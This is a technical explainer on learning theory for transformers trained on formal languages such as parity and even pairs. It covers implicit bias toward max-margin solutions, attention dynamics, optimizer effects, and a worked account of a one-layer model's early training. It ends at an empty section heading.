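# How gradient descent trains transformers on formal languages: phases, implicit bias and convergence guarantees

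## What does it mean for a transformer to learn a formal language?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. Before training, its weights are zeros or random numbers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly lowers a measure of error on example data. For most tasks, many different settings of the weights would bring that error close to zero, but networks with these settings can give different outputs on new inputs. Some learning theorists study which of these settings gradient descent reaches, in what order the parts of the network get there, and how fast. Proving such results for networks of commercial size is too hard, so they study transformers with one or a few attention layers, trained on formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings with an exact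 rule for membership.

### Languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {a, b}, and a string is a finite sequence of them, such as aab. A formal language over the alphabet is any set of these strings, finite or infinite. A recognizer accepts or rejects each string it is given, and the language it recognizes is the set of strings it accepts. A transformer has learned a language when training on labelled examples has made it a recognizer for that language. The label is +1 for strings in the language and −1 for all others.

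Two languages over {a, b} recur throughout this theory. *Parity* contains the strings with an even number of b's, so abba belongs to it and aab does not. *Even pairs* contains the strings in which ab and ba together occur an even number of times. For example, aabba belongs because ab and ba each occur once, for a total of two. Each occurrence marks a place where the string switches letters, and a string that switches an even number of times ends on the letter it started with. Checking even pairs therefore only requires comparing the first and last symbols, whereas parity depends on every symbol.

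A deterministic finite automaton reads a string from left to right and stores only its current state, which is one of finitely many. The automaton for parity has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. An a leaves the state unchanged, a b flips it, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in Even. On aab, its states after each symbol are Even, Even and Odd, so it rejects the string. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it, so parity is regular.

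The star-free languages are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" operation, which repeats a piece any number of times. The empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, even though they repeat ab, because they are exactly the strings that do not begin with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The strings with an even number of a's and nothing else (aa, aaaa, …) form a regular language that is not star-free, because recognizing it requires counting modulo two. Parity is not star-free for the same reason, whereas even pairs is star-free.

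Context-free languages include all the regular languages and more. A context-free grammar generates strings using rules that replace placeholders with symbols and further placeholders. For example, the rules S → (S)S and S → nothing generate the correctly balanced bracket strings, which include (())() but not )(. This set of strings is known as a Dyck language. No finite automaton recognizes it, because the automaton would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets. Capping the nesting depth makes the language regular, and even star-free.

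### The one-layer model

Most of the proofs concern a transformer with one attention layer and one output layer. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) gives a useful reference version of this model. Each token, a symbol at a position, becomes a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. At position i, the 1 is in coordinate 2i − 1 for an *a* and coordinate 2i for a *b*, so no two tokens share a coordinate.

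The last token of the string, xₙ, determines where the attention goes. Each token xᵢ receives an attention score

sᵢ = xᵢ · W xₙ / λ,

where W is a trained matrix and λ a fixed scaling constant. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The prediction for the string X is

T(X) = u · (α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ),

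where the trained vector u is the output layer. A positive T(X) means "accept", a negative one "reject". Because the embeddings are one-hot, u · xᵢ simply picks out one coordinate of u, the token score of xᵢ. T(X) is the average of the token scores, weighted by attention.

A standard transformer layer has separate key and query matrices, which this model merges into W, and separate value and output weights, which it merges into u. Merging them does not change what the model can compute, but it does change training, because gradient descent on a product of two matrices follows a different path from gradient descent on its factors. The model also omits layer normalization (a rescaling step inside real transformers) and has a single attention head.

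The string aab, for example, has tokens e₁, e₃ and e₆, where eₖ is the vector with its 1 in coordinate k. If W is zero, all three attention scores are zero and each token gets a weight of 1/3. The attention layer then outputs (1/3, 0, 1/3, 0, 0, 1/3), and T(aab) = (u₁ + u₃ + u₆)/3. If the token scores are u₁ = 1, u₃ = 0 and u₆ = −2, then T(aab) = −1/3 and the model rejects the string, which is correct for both parity and even pairs. If W instead gave the last token a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and left the others at zero, the weights would be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the model would reject the string by a larger margin, with an output of −3/4.

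Uniform attention cannot solve even pairs, whatever u is. Among the strings of length two, aa and bb belong to the language and ab and ba do not. When both attention weights are 1/2, T(aa) + T(bb) and T(ab) + T(ba) both equal (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/2, but correct classification requires the first sum to be positive and the second negative. The attention weights have to depend on the last token, and in this model only W can create that dependence.

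### Gradient descent and the loss

For a string X with label y, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y T(X))). It equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the output is zero, grows when the output has the wrong sign, and shrinks towards zero as the output grows in the right direction. In the example above, the outputs −1/3 and −3/4 give losses of 0.54 and 0.39. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after every predicted label is correct. The theory of max-margin solutions starts from this fact.

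Write θ for all the trained numbers, here u and W, and L(θ) for the average loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each of them. Gradient descent repeats the step

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ),

with a step size η, the learning rate. Gradient flow is the idealization in which the steps become infinitely small and θ moves along a smooth curve, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). It makes proofs easier, at the price of ignoring whatever large steps do.

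Training starts from an initialization θ₀, which Huang and colleagues set to zero, so attention is uniform and every prediction is 0. A single step on aab alone would then lower u₁, u₃ and u₆ by η/6 each, because the loss has slope 1/2 in the output and each token gets a third of the attention weight. On the full data set, other strings push the same numbers back up. In even pairs, as many accepted strings as rejected ones start with a, for any length above one. Huang and colleagues list this cancellation among the difficulties of their proof.

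Practitioners average the loss over a finite sample, but theorists often prefer the population loss, the expected loss over the entire distribution of inputs, because it removes sampling noise from the argument. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) uses a population loss over strings of random, unbounded length, with squared error in place of the logistic function. Huang and colleagues average over every string up to a maximum length and give each length equal weight.

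### Expressivity, trainability and generalization

"Can a transformer learn parity?" combines three questions. The first is expressivity, which is whether some setting of the weights makes the model recognize the language. The second is trainability, which is whether gradient descent reaches such a setting from its initialization. The third is generalization, which is whether the trained model is correct on strings it has not seen.

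Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. It clearly is, since training cannot find weights that solve the task if none exist. But a failed training run does not show why it failed. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that the loss landscape may be too rugged for gradient descent to find a solution, or there may be no solution.

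The trouble standard transformers have with parity is at least partly of the first kind. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) recount that Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 how a transformer with layer normalization can represent parity, but found that gradient descent did not reach such a solution in practice. Hahn and Rofin's explanation is that the weights that compute parity on long strings sit at isolated points, where a tiny change in the weights produces a very different function.

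The gap also appears in SpamLang, a synthetic language described in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), in which each sequence repeats a single randomly drawn symbol. After the first symbol, the model only has to copy. Hand-picked weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any number of symbols, even with two-dimensional embeddings. Yet trained transformers do worse as the number of symbols grows. In one respect, SpamLang is stronger evidence of the gap than parity, because its rule is so simple.

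Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, try to measure the gap as a volume. They call a string insensitive if changing any single symbol leaves the right answer the same. They prove that a randomly initialized transformer almost surely computes a function with many insensitive strings once inputs are long enough, and conclude that a language without any, such as parity, is unlearnable. Even pairs also has no insensitive strings of length two or more, because changing the first or last symbol always flips the answer. Yet transformers trained on even pairs with strings of up to 40 symbols averaged 99% accuracy on strings of up to 500 in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024). This does not contradict the theorem, which requires a fixed margin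 of confidence on arbitrarily long inputs, but the theorem is a poor guide to what training achieves at the lengths people test.

Transformers did far worse on parity in the same experiments, with 56% accuracy where guessing gives about 50%. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they failed to fit the training strings or failed to extend the rule beyond them. A model can fit the training strings without generalizing, because infinitely many languages agree with parity on all strings of up to 40 symbols and differ on longer ones. One such language accepts every longer string. No training set of strings up to that length can distinguish these languages from parity, so which one the trained model recognizes depends on the architecture and the training method.

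Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. On some tasks, no amount of data or training time produced any non-trivial generalization, although the models had the capacity to fit the training data perfectly. The detailed results depend on how one poses the task. Delétang and colleagues had networks map strings to strings, and their transformers struggled with even pairs. Butoi and colleagues trained recognizers instead and found the opposite.

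The third question can remain open even after convergence is proved. In the even pairs setting of Huang and colleagues, the training set contains every string up to the maximum length, so the only unseen strings are longer ones, which contain tokens whose coordinates in u and W never receive a gradient.

### Why theorists use formal languages

Unlike natural text, a formal language has a known rule against which to check a model. Every label is therefore correct, the supply of examples is unlimited, and one can work out the population loss on paper. Often one can write down the right weights as well. Han and Ghoshdastidar study the language of all strings that contain a particular symbol s, from an alphabet of d symbols. Their model ignores positions, computes attention from an extra token in front of the string, and subtracts 1 from the output. Suppose s has a token score of 2 and an attention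 score of ln(4d/ε²), and every other symbol has zero for both. If s occurs, nearly all the attention goes to it and the output is close to 2 − 1 = 1. If s does not occur, the output is exactly −1. The population loss is then at most ε. For ten symbols and ε = 0.1, each s gets 4,000 times the attention weight of any other token. Once the target weights are known, a proof can track how far each layer is from them at every training step.

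Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by lengthening the strings, enlarging the alphabet, nesting the brackets more deeply, or making parity depend on only k of the positions, and see which change makes training fail. The drawback is that these experiments are far removed from the systems people care about. Butoi and colleagues leave open why transformers do so much better on natural language than on formal languages, and until someone explains that, a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

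Most theory before 2025 concerned expressivity. For example, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, characterize transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Parity is not star-free, so these transformers cannot recognize it. They remark that their model is in this sense more realistic than ordinary softmax attention, which can compute parity in theory but does not learn it in practice. However, gradient descent could not train their model directly, because an all-or-nothing choice of position has zero gradient almost everywhere.

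*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that place transformers among classes of Boolean circuits. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can recognize any context-free language if it repeats some of its layers about log N times on a string of length N and has on the order of N⁶ blank symbols to work with. For a string of 100 symbols, that is around a trillion blanks, and the paper calls training at that scale potentially impractical.

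Proofs about training on formal languages are much newer. Strobl and colleagues set trainability aside in their survey, and Huang and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that there had been "little effort" to understand training dynamics in language recognition. A year later, Han and Ghoshdastidar described the theory as "rather recent".

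## Which solution does gradient descent prefer when many fit the data?

When many settings of the weights fit the training data, gradient descent often ends up at a particular kind. Learning theorists call this tendency implicit bias. They understand it best for linear classifiers, and they often try to reduce attention to that case.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier accepts an input x when w · x is positive and rejects it when w · x is negative. The inputs with w · x = 0 form a hyperplane (in the plane, a line), and the margin is the distance from this hyperplane to the nearest training example. Scaling w leaves the hyperplane where it is, so the margin depends only on the direction of w. The max-margin direction is the direction of the shortest vector ŵ with

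yₙ (ŵ · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example xₙ with label yₙ.

An older classification method, the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), solves exactly this problem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss finds the same direction, although the margin appears nowhere in the loss. If some w classifies all the training examples correctly, then after t steps

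w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The norm of w therefore grows like log t, and its direction tends to that of ŵ. This holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size.

If an accepted example is at (1, 0) and a rejected one is at (−3, −1), any w with w₁ > 0 and 3w₁ + w₂ > 0 classifies both correctly. These directions span about 162 degrees. The max-margin direction is (1, 0). Its boundary is the vertical axis, at distance 1 from the accepted example and 3 from the rejected one.

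Suppose training starts at w = (0, 0) with the exponential loss exp(−y w · x), which has the same tail as the logistic loss but gives simpler numbers. Each example pulls w in the direction yx with strength exp(−y w · x). At the start both strengths are 1, so the pulls sum to (1, 0) + (3, 1) = (4, 1), about 14 degrees away from the max-margin direction. Once w is near (5, 0), the strengths are roughly e⁻⁵ and e⁻¹⁵, and the nearer example pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the other. In any separable data set, as w grows, the examples with the smallest margin, called the support vectors, come to dominate the gradient, and the direction of w becomes a combination of them alone.

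With infinitely small steps, this example has an exact solution. The coordinate w₂ never exceeds (1/7) ln(9/2) ≈ 0.21, while w₁ grows like log t. At around t = 150, w₁ is 5 and w is 2.5 degrees away from the max-margin direction. The angle takes until about t = 22,000 to halve, and by then the loss has fallen from 0.0067 to 0.000045. Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the loss falls like 1/t but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so the margin can still be improving when the loss already looks negligible.

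They illustrate this with a convolutional image classifier, to which the theorem does not strictly apply. Training it ten times longer, from epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, lowered its validation error only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The growing weights make the network more confident, so each remaining mistake adds more to the loss.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the margin matters because standard bounds guarantee good predictions on new data for predictors with a large margin. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, apply this argument to an attention layer without softmax. Their model takes a list of labelled points x₁, …, x_N from one classification task, followed by an unlabelled point. It multiplies the average of the yᵢxᵢ by a trained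 matrix W and then by the new point. This prediction is linear in W, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly. Magen and Vardi prove that, after training on enough tasks, the max-margin W predicts well on a new task from roughly k/R⁴ labelled points, where R is the strength of the signal and k is the dimension of a subspace the tasks share. A method that uses only data from the new task needs about d/R⁴ points, where d is the full dimension. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, that is about a hundred times as many.

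Guarantees weaken once the model is no longer linear. The best-studied case is homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor z multiplies the output by a fixed power of z. For these networks, the general theorems guarantee convergence only to a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may be a saddle. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) show in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that gradient flow always reaches the best solution for a two-layer linear network with one-hot inputs and a specially constructed initialization, though it can stay near a saddle for arbitrarily long.

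### Attention as token selection

Softmax attention is not homogeneous, so it needs its own analysis. In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) found that training attention also resembles an SVM, but this SVM separates tokens from each other instead of separating accepted from rejected examples. They take a one-layer model much like the reference model of the previous section, freeze the output layer and train only the attention matrix W. The "optimal" token in each input is the one with the highest product of token score and label. Since the attention layer returns a weighted average of the tokens, the loss is lowest when the optimal token has all the weight. No finite W achieves that, because the softmax gives every token a positive weight. Gradient descent therefore tends to keep enlarging W, as it did with w in the linear case.

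The corresponding SVM problem is to find the smallest W for which

(x_opt − xₜ) · W z ≥ 1 for every other token xₜ in every input,

where z is the token that determines the attention (xₙ in the reference model). The left-hand side is the lead of the optimal token's attention score over that of xₜ. If W is R times the solution of this problem, the lead is at least R. In a string of ten tokens, the optimal token then has an attention weight of at least 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᴿ), which is 94% for R = 5 and 99.96% for R = 10.

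The softmax, not the loss, supplies the exponential tail that causes this behaviour. The analysis in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023), an earlier paper on a simpler model, therefore covers any smooth, strictly decreasing loss.

Unlike in logistic regression, the solution gradient descent reaches can depend on the starting point. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it can converge to a locally optimal direction, in which each selected token has a better score (again multiplied by the label) than its closest rivals for attention, but not always the best in the input. They prove convergence to the global solution if the first gradient step already favours the optimal token in every input and later steps preserve a minimum lead. They also ran 500 random instances, each with five inputs of five tokens, at each of several embedding dimensions. The share of runs that found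 the global solution approached 100% as the dimension grew, but it is still a conjecture that a large dimension suffices.

Attending to one token is enough for tasks such as detecting whether a particular symbol occurs, but parity cannot be computed from a single token. With a frozen linear output layer, training pushes attention towards one token whatever the task. With a nonlinear network after the attention layer, attention can spread over several tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues propose a more general SVM formula for that case, which they support with experiments but do not prove. When the output layer is trained too, it can have its own max-margin direction, as in the proof for even pairs.

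### Separate key and query matrices

In real transformers, gradient descent updates a key matrix K and a query matrix Q separately instead of their product W = KQᵀ, and this changes the implicit bias.

The reason involves the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm, which measures size in the SVM problem above, is the square root of the sum of their squares. When K and Q are the trained parameters, the relevant size is (‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²)/2, again in Frobenius norms. Its smallest possible value for a given product W is the sum of W's singular values, called the nuclear norm.

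Suppose two matrices both satisfy the SVM constraints, one with singular values 1 and 1, the other with 1.5 and 0. The first has the smaller Frobenius norm (1.41 versus 1.5), but the second has the smaller nuclear norm (1.5 versus 2). Training K and Q separately favours a small nuclear norm and therefore low-rank matrices, whose attention scores depend on few directions of the embedding space. Both matrices select the right tokens on the training data, but they can select different tokens on new inputs.

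Tarzanagh and colleagues proved the nuclear-norm result for the regularization path, which is the path of solutions found by minimizing the loss under a cap on the weights and letting the cap grow. Gradient descent followed the same pattern in their experiments. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, then proved the result for gradient flow itself. Their proof requires K and Q to be diagonal, or to start out aligned with the data in a particular way. It also assumes that the direction of W converges and that all the non-optimal tokens of an input have the same token score. There is good evidence for the low-rank bias, but no proof yet from an ordinary random initialization.

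### How quickly attention sharpens

The results so far give the direction in which W converges but not the rate. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, gave the first rates, for a merged W and normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that the steps do not shrink as the loss flattens out. With a frozen output layer, the norm of W grows in proportion to t, and the distance between its direction and the max-margin direction falls at least as fast as t^(−3/4). The result requires a small initialization, which can be in any direction. Plain gradient descent with a constant step size also converges to the global solution under these conditions.

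The conditions on the data are strict. As in the proof of Sheen and colleagues, the non-optimal tokens of an input must have equal scores, and tokens from different inputs must be nearly orthogonal. Formal languages easily violate the second condition. In the one-hot encoding of the previous section, two tokens are either orthogonal or identical, and aaab and aabb share three tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a training set that contains every string up to some length.

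Vasudeva and colleagues also analyze training W and the output layer together from zero, on inputs made of random Gaussian tokens and one longer, informative token. The loss falls at least as fast as exp(−c t^(1/3)) for some constant c, but the bound on the error in W's direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Much of this slowdown comes from the step size for W, which they shrink by an extra factor of 1/(t + 1) to make the proof work. They guarantee that the output layer reaches at least a quarter of the maximum margin in the limit. The embedding dimension must be at least on the order of n⁴ for n training inputs, and n⁴ is 100 million when n = 100.

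### Squared loss in the match-and-copy task

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) describes a task that a model trained with squared loss cannot fit exactly with finite weights. Such a fit is often possible with squared loss, and training can then stop, so max-margin behaviour seems unlikely in those cases. Each input in the task is a sequence of random Gaussian vectors followed by a query vector, which is correlated with exactly one of them, at a random position. The model has to output the vector right after the match. Memorizing pairs does not help, because every sequence contains new vectors. In the paper's experiments, standard transformers solve the task with two attention heads. One head marks each position with information about the vector before it. The other, called an induction head, uses these marks to find the match and copy the vector after it.

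For the proof, Gonon and colleagues simplify the task by making the query an exact copy of the matching vector. They also simplify the model by fixing the first head and the value matrix at their ideal settings and training only the merged key-query matrix W of the second head. The output is a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, and it approaches the target when nearly all the weight is on the correct vector. They prove that, with high probability over the random training data, no finite W brings the error to zero. A training run that drives the error towards zero must therefore send the norm of W to infinity.

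They prove that in such a run the direction of W tends to the max-margin direction and the norm of W grows like (‖Ŵ‖/2) log t, where Ŵ is the SVM solution. To see where the factor of 1/2 comes from, let m be the lead of the correct token. The output error is proportional to e⁻ᵐ, so the squared loss is proportional to e⁻²ᵐ. The gradient shrinks at the same rate as the loss, so m grows like (1/2) log t, half as fast as with the logistic loss.

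This result assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the sum of the squared gradient norms stays finite, and that certain interaction terms, which arise under squared loss but not logistic loss, become negligible late in training. Gonon and colleagues checked these assumptions on one representative run. In other configurations, the cosine similarity between W and the max-margin direction generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 before training ended, and they cannot tell whether these runs were slow or were converging to something else. They also leave open what happens when K and Q are trained separately.

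### Why joint training concentrates attention

Only concentrated attention can solve the match-and-copy task. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) examines whether attention also concentrates when the task does not require it. Entropy measures how evenly the attention weight is spread, and it is zero when one token has all of it. The model multiplies a trained matrix V, whose columns act as the tokens' value vectors, by the softmax of a trained vector a, which contains the attention scores. The loss is logistic and is lower when the output points along a fixed target vector β. Evenly spread attention can fit this target as well as any other kind, since every column of V could grow along β.

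Write sᵢ for the attention weight of token i, and uᵢ for the inner product of its value vector with β, which acts as its token score. Under gradient flow,

duᵢ/dt = γ ‖β‖² sᵢ and daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ (uᵢ − ū),

where ū is the average of the token scores, weighted by attention, and γ is a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls. According to the first equation, a token's score rises faster the more attention the token has. According to the second, a token gains attention score if its token score is above average and loses it otherwise. Together these effects amplify any initial difference. If two tokens start with equal attention and token scores of 0.1 and 0, both token scores rise at the same speed for an instant. The first token then pulls ahead in attention, its score rises faster, and the gap widens.

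Varre and colleagues prove that if attention starts out even and the initial token scores all differ, the loss goes to zero and all the attention ends up on the token with the highest initial score. In this model, the random starting weights therefore determine which token is chosen, regardless of the tokens' content.

The bound guarantees only very slow convergence. For ten tokens and a smallest initial gap of 0.1, the time integral of γ must reach 100 before the bound guarantees that a rival has at most half the winner's weight, and this integral grows only like log t. In the simulations, attention became one-hot within the run, so the bound is probably very loose.

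With squared loss, attention sharpens only partway, because the model fits the target with finite weights and the gradient vanishes before attention sharpens fully. This is consistent with the match-and-copy result, where the value matrix is frozen and the model can reduce the error only by sharpening attention. Here, the values can adapt too. The concentration also depends on the softmax. Varre and colleagues did not observe it when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, because tokens no longer compete for a fixed total.

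They offer this mechanism as one explanation of attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first) that receive most of the attention in many heads of large language models, even where their content seems irrelevant. If every position has its own attention scores but must produce the same target vector, then by this argument all positions should concentrate their attention on the same token. Other researchers have proposed that sinks serve a purpose, such as switching a head off when it has nothing to contribute. The two explanations are compatible, because a head that needs a constant output could also get it by spreading attention evenly, and the training dynamics may explain why it concentrates attention on one token instead.

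The evidence from actual transformers is suggestive. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the sequence, and counted the heads that put more than 90% of their attention on the first token at positions where the text was random. Such heads were consistently more common when the attention weights were positive and normalized to sum to one. They also compared two existing 7-billion-parameter language models, matched in hyperparameters and compute, and found much more concentrated attention in the softmax model than in the sigmoid one. But these experiments compare architectures at the end of training, and do not show that the amplification in the equations caused the difference. The proof covers only a single target direction and attention scores that do not depend on the input.

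Concentrated attention can make a classifier fragile. In another experiment, every token in the input revealed the correct label, so a model could have used all of them. Yet changing one token often flipped the prediction of a one-layer, one-head softmax transformer. Adding heads and layers reduced this weakness, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

### Adam and sign-based optimizers

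Nearly all the theorems above concern gradient descent or gradient flow, but practitioners usually train transformers with Adam. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Sign descent, a simpler related method, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the weight's gradient to choose the direction.

Sign descent can reach a different solution even in the two-point example. Both coordinates of the pull on w are always positive, so sign descent increases w₁ and w₂ equally and moves along (1, 1) forever. It classifies both examples correctly, but its boundary is tilted by 45 degrees from the one that gradient descent approaches, and it would reject a new point (1, −2) that gradient descent would accept. Sign descent maximizes the ℓ∞ margin, which measures the size of w by its largest coordinate instead of its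 Euclidean length.

Soudry and colleagues observed that Adam had not reached the ℓ2 max-margin direction on a simple data set even after two million epochs. Later work proved that Adam approaches the ℓ∞ max-margin solution when the learning rate decays quickly enough. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study homogeneous networks of depth L with a learning rate proportional to t^α at step t. If α is greater than 1/L − 1/2, there is no single margin that Adam maximizes on every data set. This includes a constant learning rate for any depth above two. They prove the result in full for linear networks with one unit per layer. For wider linear networks, they rule out margins defined by any convex measure of size, including all the usual norms.

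In this regime, the relative scaling that Adam applies to the weights settles at values that depend on earlier training. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of the coordinates, and maximizes a margin specific to the run. Two runs that differ only in their starting weights can therefore end in different directions.

Batch size can also change which classifier Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies logistic regression with one example per step and constructs data sets on which Adam converges to the ordinary max-margin classifier, although full-batch Adam favours the ℓ∞ one. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, tends to the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier at any batch size. Gronich and Vardi cite a result that the limit points of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, satisfy the conditions for minimizing the loss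 under a cap on the largest weight. This cap prevents the weights from growing without limit, as all the max-margin arguments assume they do.

None of these optimizer results covers softmax attention, because they concern linear or homogeneous models or, for AdamW, weights that stay bounded. Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimizers on BERT, a transformer language model, by fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Normalized gradient descent trained nearly as fast as Adam and much faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The comparison measured speed, but two optimizers can lower the loss equally fast while approaching different solutions.

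## How does a one-layer transformer learn even pairs?

Most of the results so far freeze one layer or assume the inputs are random vectors. Huang and colleagues instead train both layers together on strings from a formal language, even pairs, which contains exactly the strings whose first and last symbols match. They divide training into two phases. In the first, attention starts to treat accepted and rejected strings differently. In the second, attention hardly changes and the output layer turns towards a max-margin direction. We can confirm most of the first phase by working through the first steps of training by hand. The theorem about the second phase is much weaker than the abstract suggests, and the bounds in the paper's appendix rule out the small loss that Huang and colleagues derive from it.

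### The training setup

The network is the one-layer model introduced at the start, with an attention matrix W and an output layer u. Each symbol at each position is a separate token with its own coordinate, so nothing the model learns about an *a* in position 3 carries over to an *a* in position 4. If the longest string has N symbols, there are 2N different tokens.

The training set contains every string of length 1 to N, or 126 strings for N = 6. The loss is the sum of the average losses at each length, so the two strings of length 1 have the same total weight as the 64 strings of length 6.

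The model can solve the task with a token score of 1 for both first-position tokens and −1 for all others. For strings that end in *a*, W then has to raise the attention to an *a* in first position and lower the attention to a *b* there, and the reverse for strings that end in *b*. If the first token of *aba* has an attention weight of 0.6, the output is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the model accepts. If the first token of *bba* has a weight of 0.3, the output is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the model rejects.

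Training starts with every weight at zero. The constant λ divides the attention scores, so a larger λ makes attention flatter for a given W. Dividing by λ also shrinks the gradient of the loss with respect to W by a factor of λ. To cancel this shrinkage, Huang and colleagues train W with learning rate ηλ and u with learning rate η up to a step t₀. After t₀, they use η for both, so the steps of W become λ times smaller at the switch.

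They defend this schedule as an approximation of a decaying learning rate or of Adam. The comparison with Adam is loose, because the schedule slows only the attention layer, and by a factor fixed in advance. Some of the stability of attention in the second phase therefore comes from the schedule rather than the task.

### The first two steps by hand

Take a string of length n with label y and output T. Let g = 1/(1 + exp(yT)), which is the steepness of the logistic loss at that output and equals 1/2 when T = 0. In a step before t₀, this string adds

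η y g αᵢ / 2ⁿ to the token score of its i-th token xᵢ, and

η y g αᵢ (u · xᵢ − T) / 2ⁿ to the entry of W for the pair (xᵢ, xₙ),

where αᵢ is the attention weight of xᵢ and xₙ is the last token. The second line means that an accepted string shifts attention towards tokens whose token score is above the current output, and a rejected string shifts attention away from them.

In the first step, every output is 0, every g is 1/2, and attention is uniform. Among the strings of length 3 with a *b* in the middle, aba and bbb belong to the language and abb and bba do not, so their contributions to the token score of that *b* cancel. The same happens for every token in strings of length 2 or more, because fixing one symbol leaves equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings. The exceptions are the strings a and b, which are both in the language because their only symbol is both first and last. No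 rejected string of length 1 offsets them, so each adds η · (1/2) · (1/2) = η/4 to the score of its own token. W does not change, since all token scores and outputs are still zero.

After this step, the model outputs η/(4n) for every string of length n, whether or not the string belongs to the language. This small positive output favors the correct label for accepted strings and the wrong label for rejected ones. In the second step, the length-1 strings raise the first-position scores by almost η/4 again. For η = 0.1 and N = 6, these scores rise from 0.025 to 0.0495.

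The other token scores now start to fall. Because rejected strings have outputs of the wrong sign, their g is larger than that of accepted strings by about η/(8n), and the two groups no longer cancel. The token score at position i becomes approximately

−(η²/32) · (1/i² + 1/(i+1)² + … + 1/N²).

With the same η and N, this comes to −0.00015 at the second position and −0.000009 at the sixth. The value falls furthest at the second position because every string of length 2 or more has a token there, while only the longest strings have one at the sixth.

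Attention also starts to change. The first token's score exceeds the output by (η/4)(1 − 1/n), so accepted strings raise the entry of W for a matching first and last symbol, and rejected strings lower the entry for a mismatch. Each change has size of about η²(n − 1)/(32n²), or η²/144 for n = 3. For the remaining tokens, the effects of accepted and rejected strings again nearly cancel, leaving changes of order η³.

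Every component of the solution now has the right sign but is still tiny. With η = 0.1 and λ = 2, the first token's attention weight in aba has risen from 0.333333 to 0.333341.

The symmetry that shortens this calculation lasts throughout training. Huang and colleagues prove that a token's score always depends only on its position, and that its attention score depends only on its position, the string's length and, for the first token, whether it matches the last. All accepted strings of the same length therefore have the same output, and so do all rejected ones. For N = 6, this leaves 11 cases to follow instead of 126 strings.

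### Why the strings of length 1 matter

Without the strings a and b, zero initialization would be a stationary point, so gradient descent would never leave it and every output would stay at 0. The gradient for u would vanish because the contributions of the longer strings cancel, and the gradient for W would vanish because every token score is zero.

This point is a saddle. The loss falls if the first-position scores rise slightly while attention shifts by a larger amount, towards the first token in accepted strings and away from it in rejected ones. Training would therefore also start from small random weights, but the proof uses exact zeros and depends on two strings to break the tie.

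The length-1 strings a and b also determine the sign of the solution. A mirror-image solution has a negative score at the first position and positive scores elsewhere, and it attends to the first token when the string should be rejected. It classifies all strings of length 2 or more correctly but rejects a and b. Without length-1 strings in the training data, training from a random start could presumably end in either solution.

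### What the first-phase theorem states

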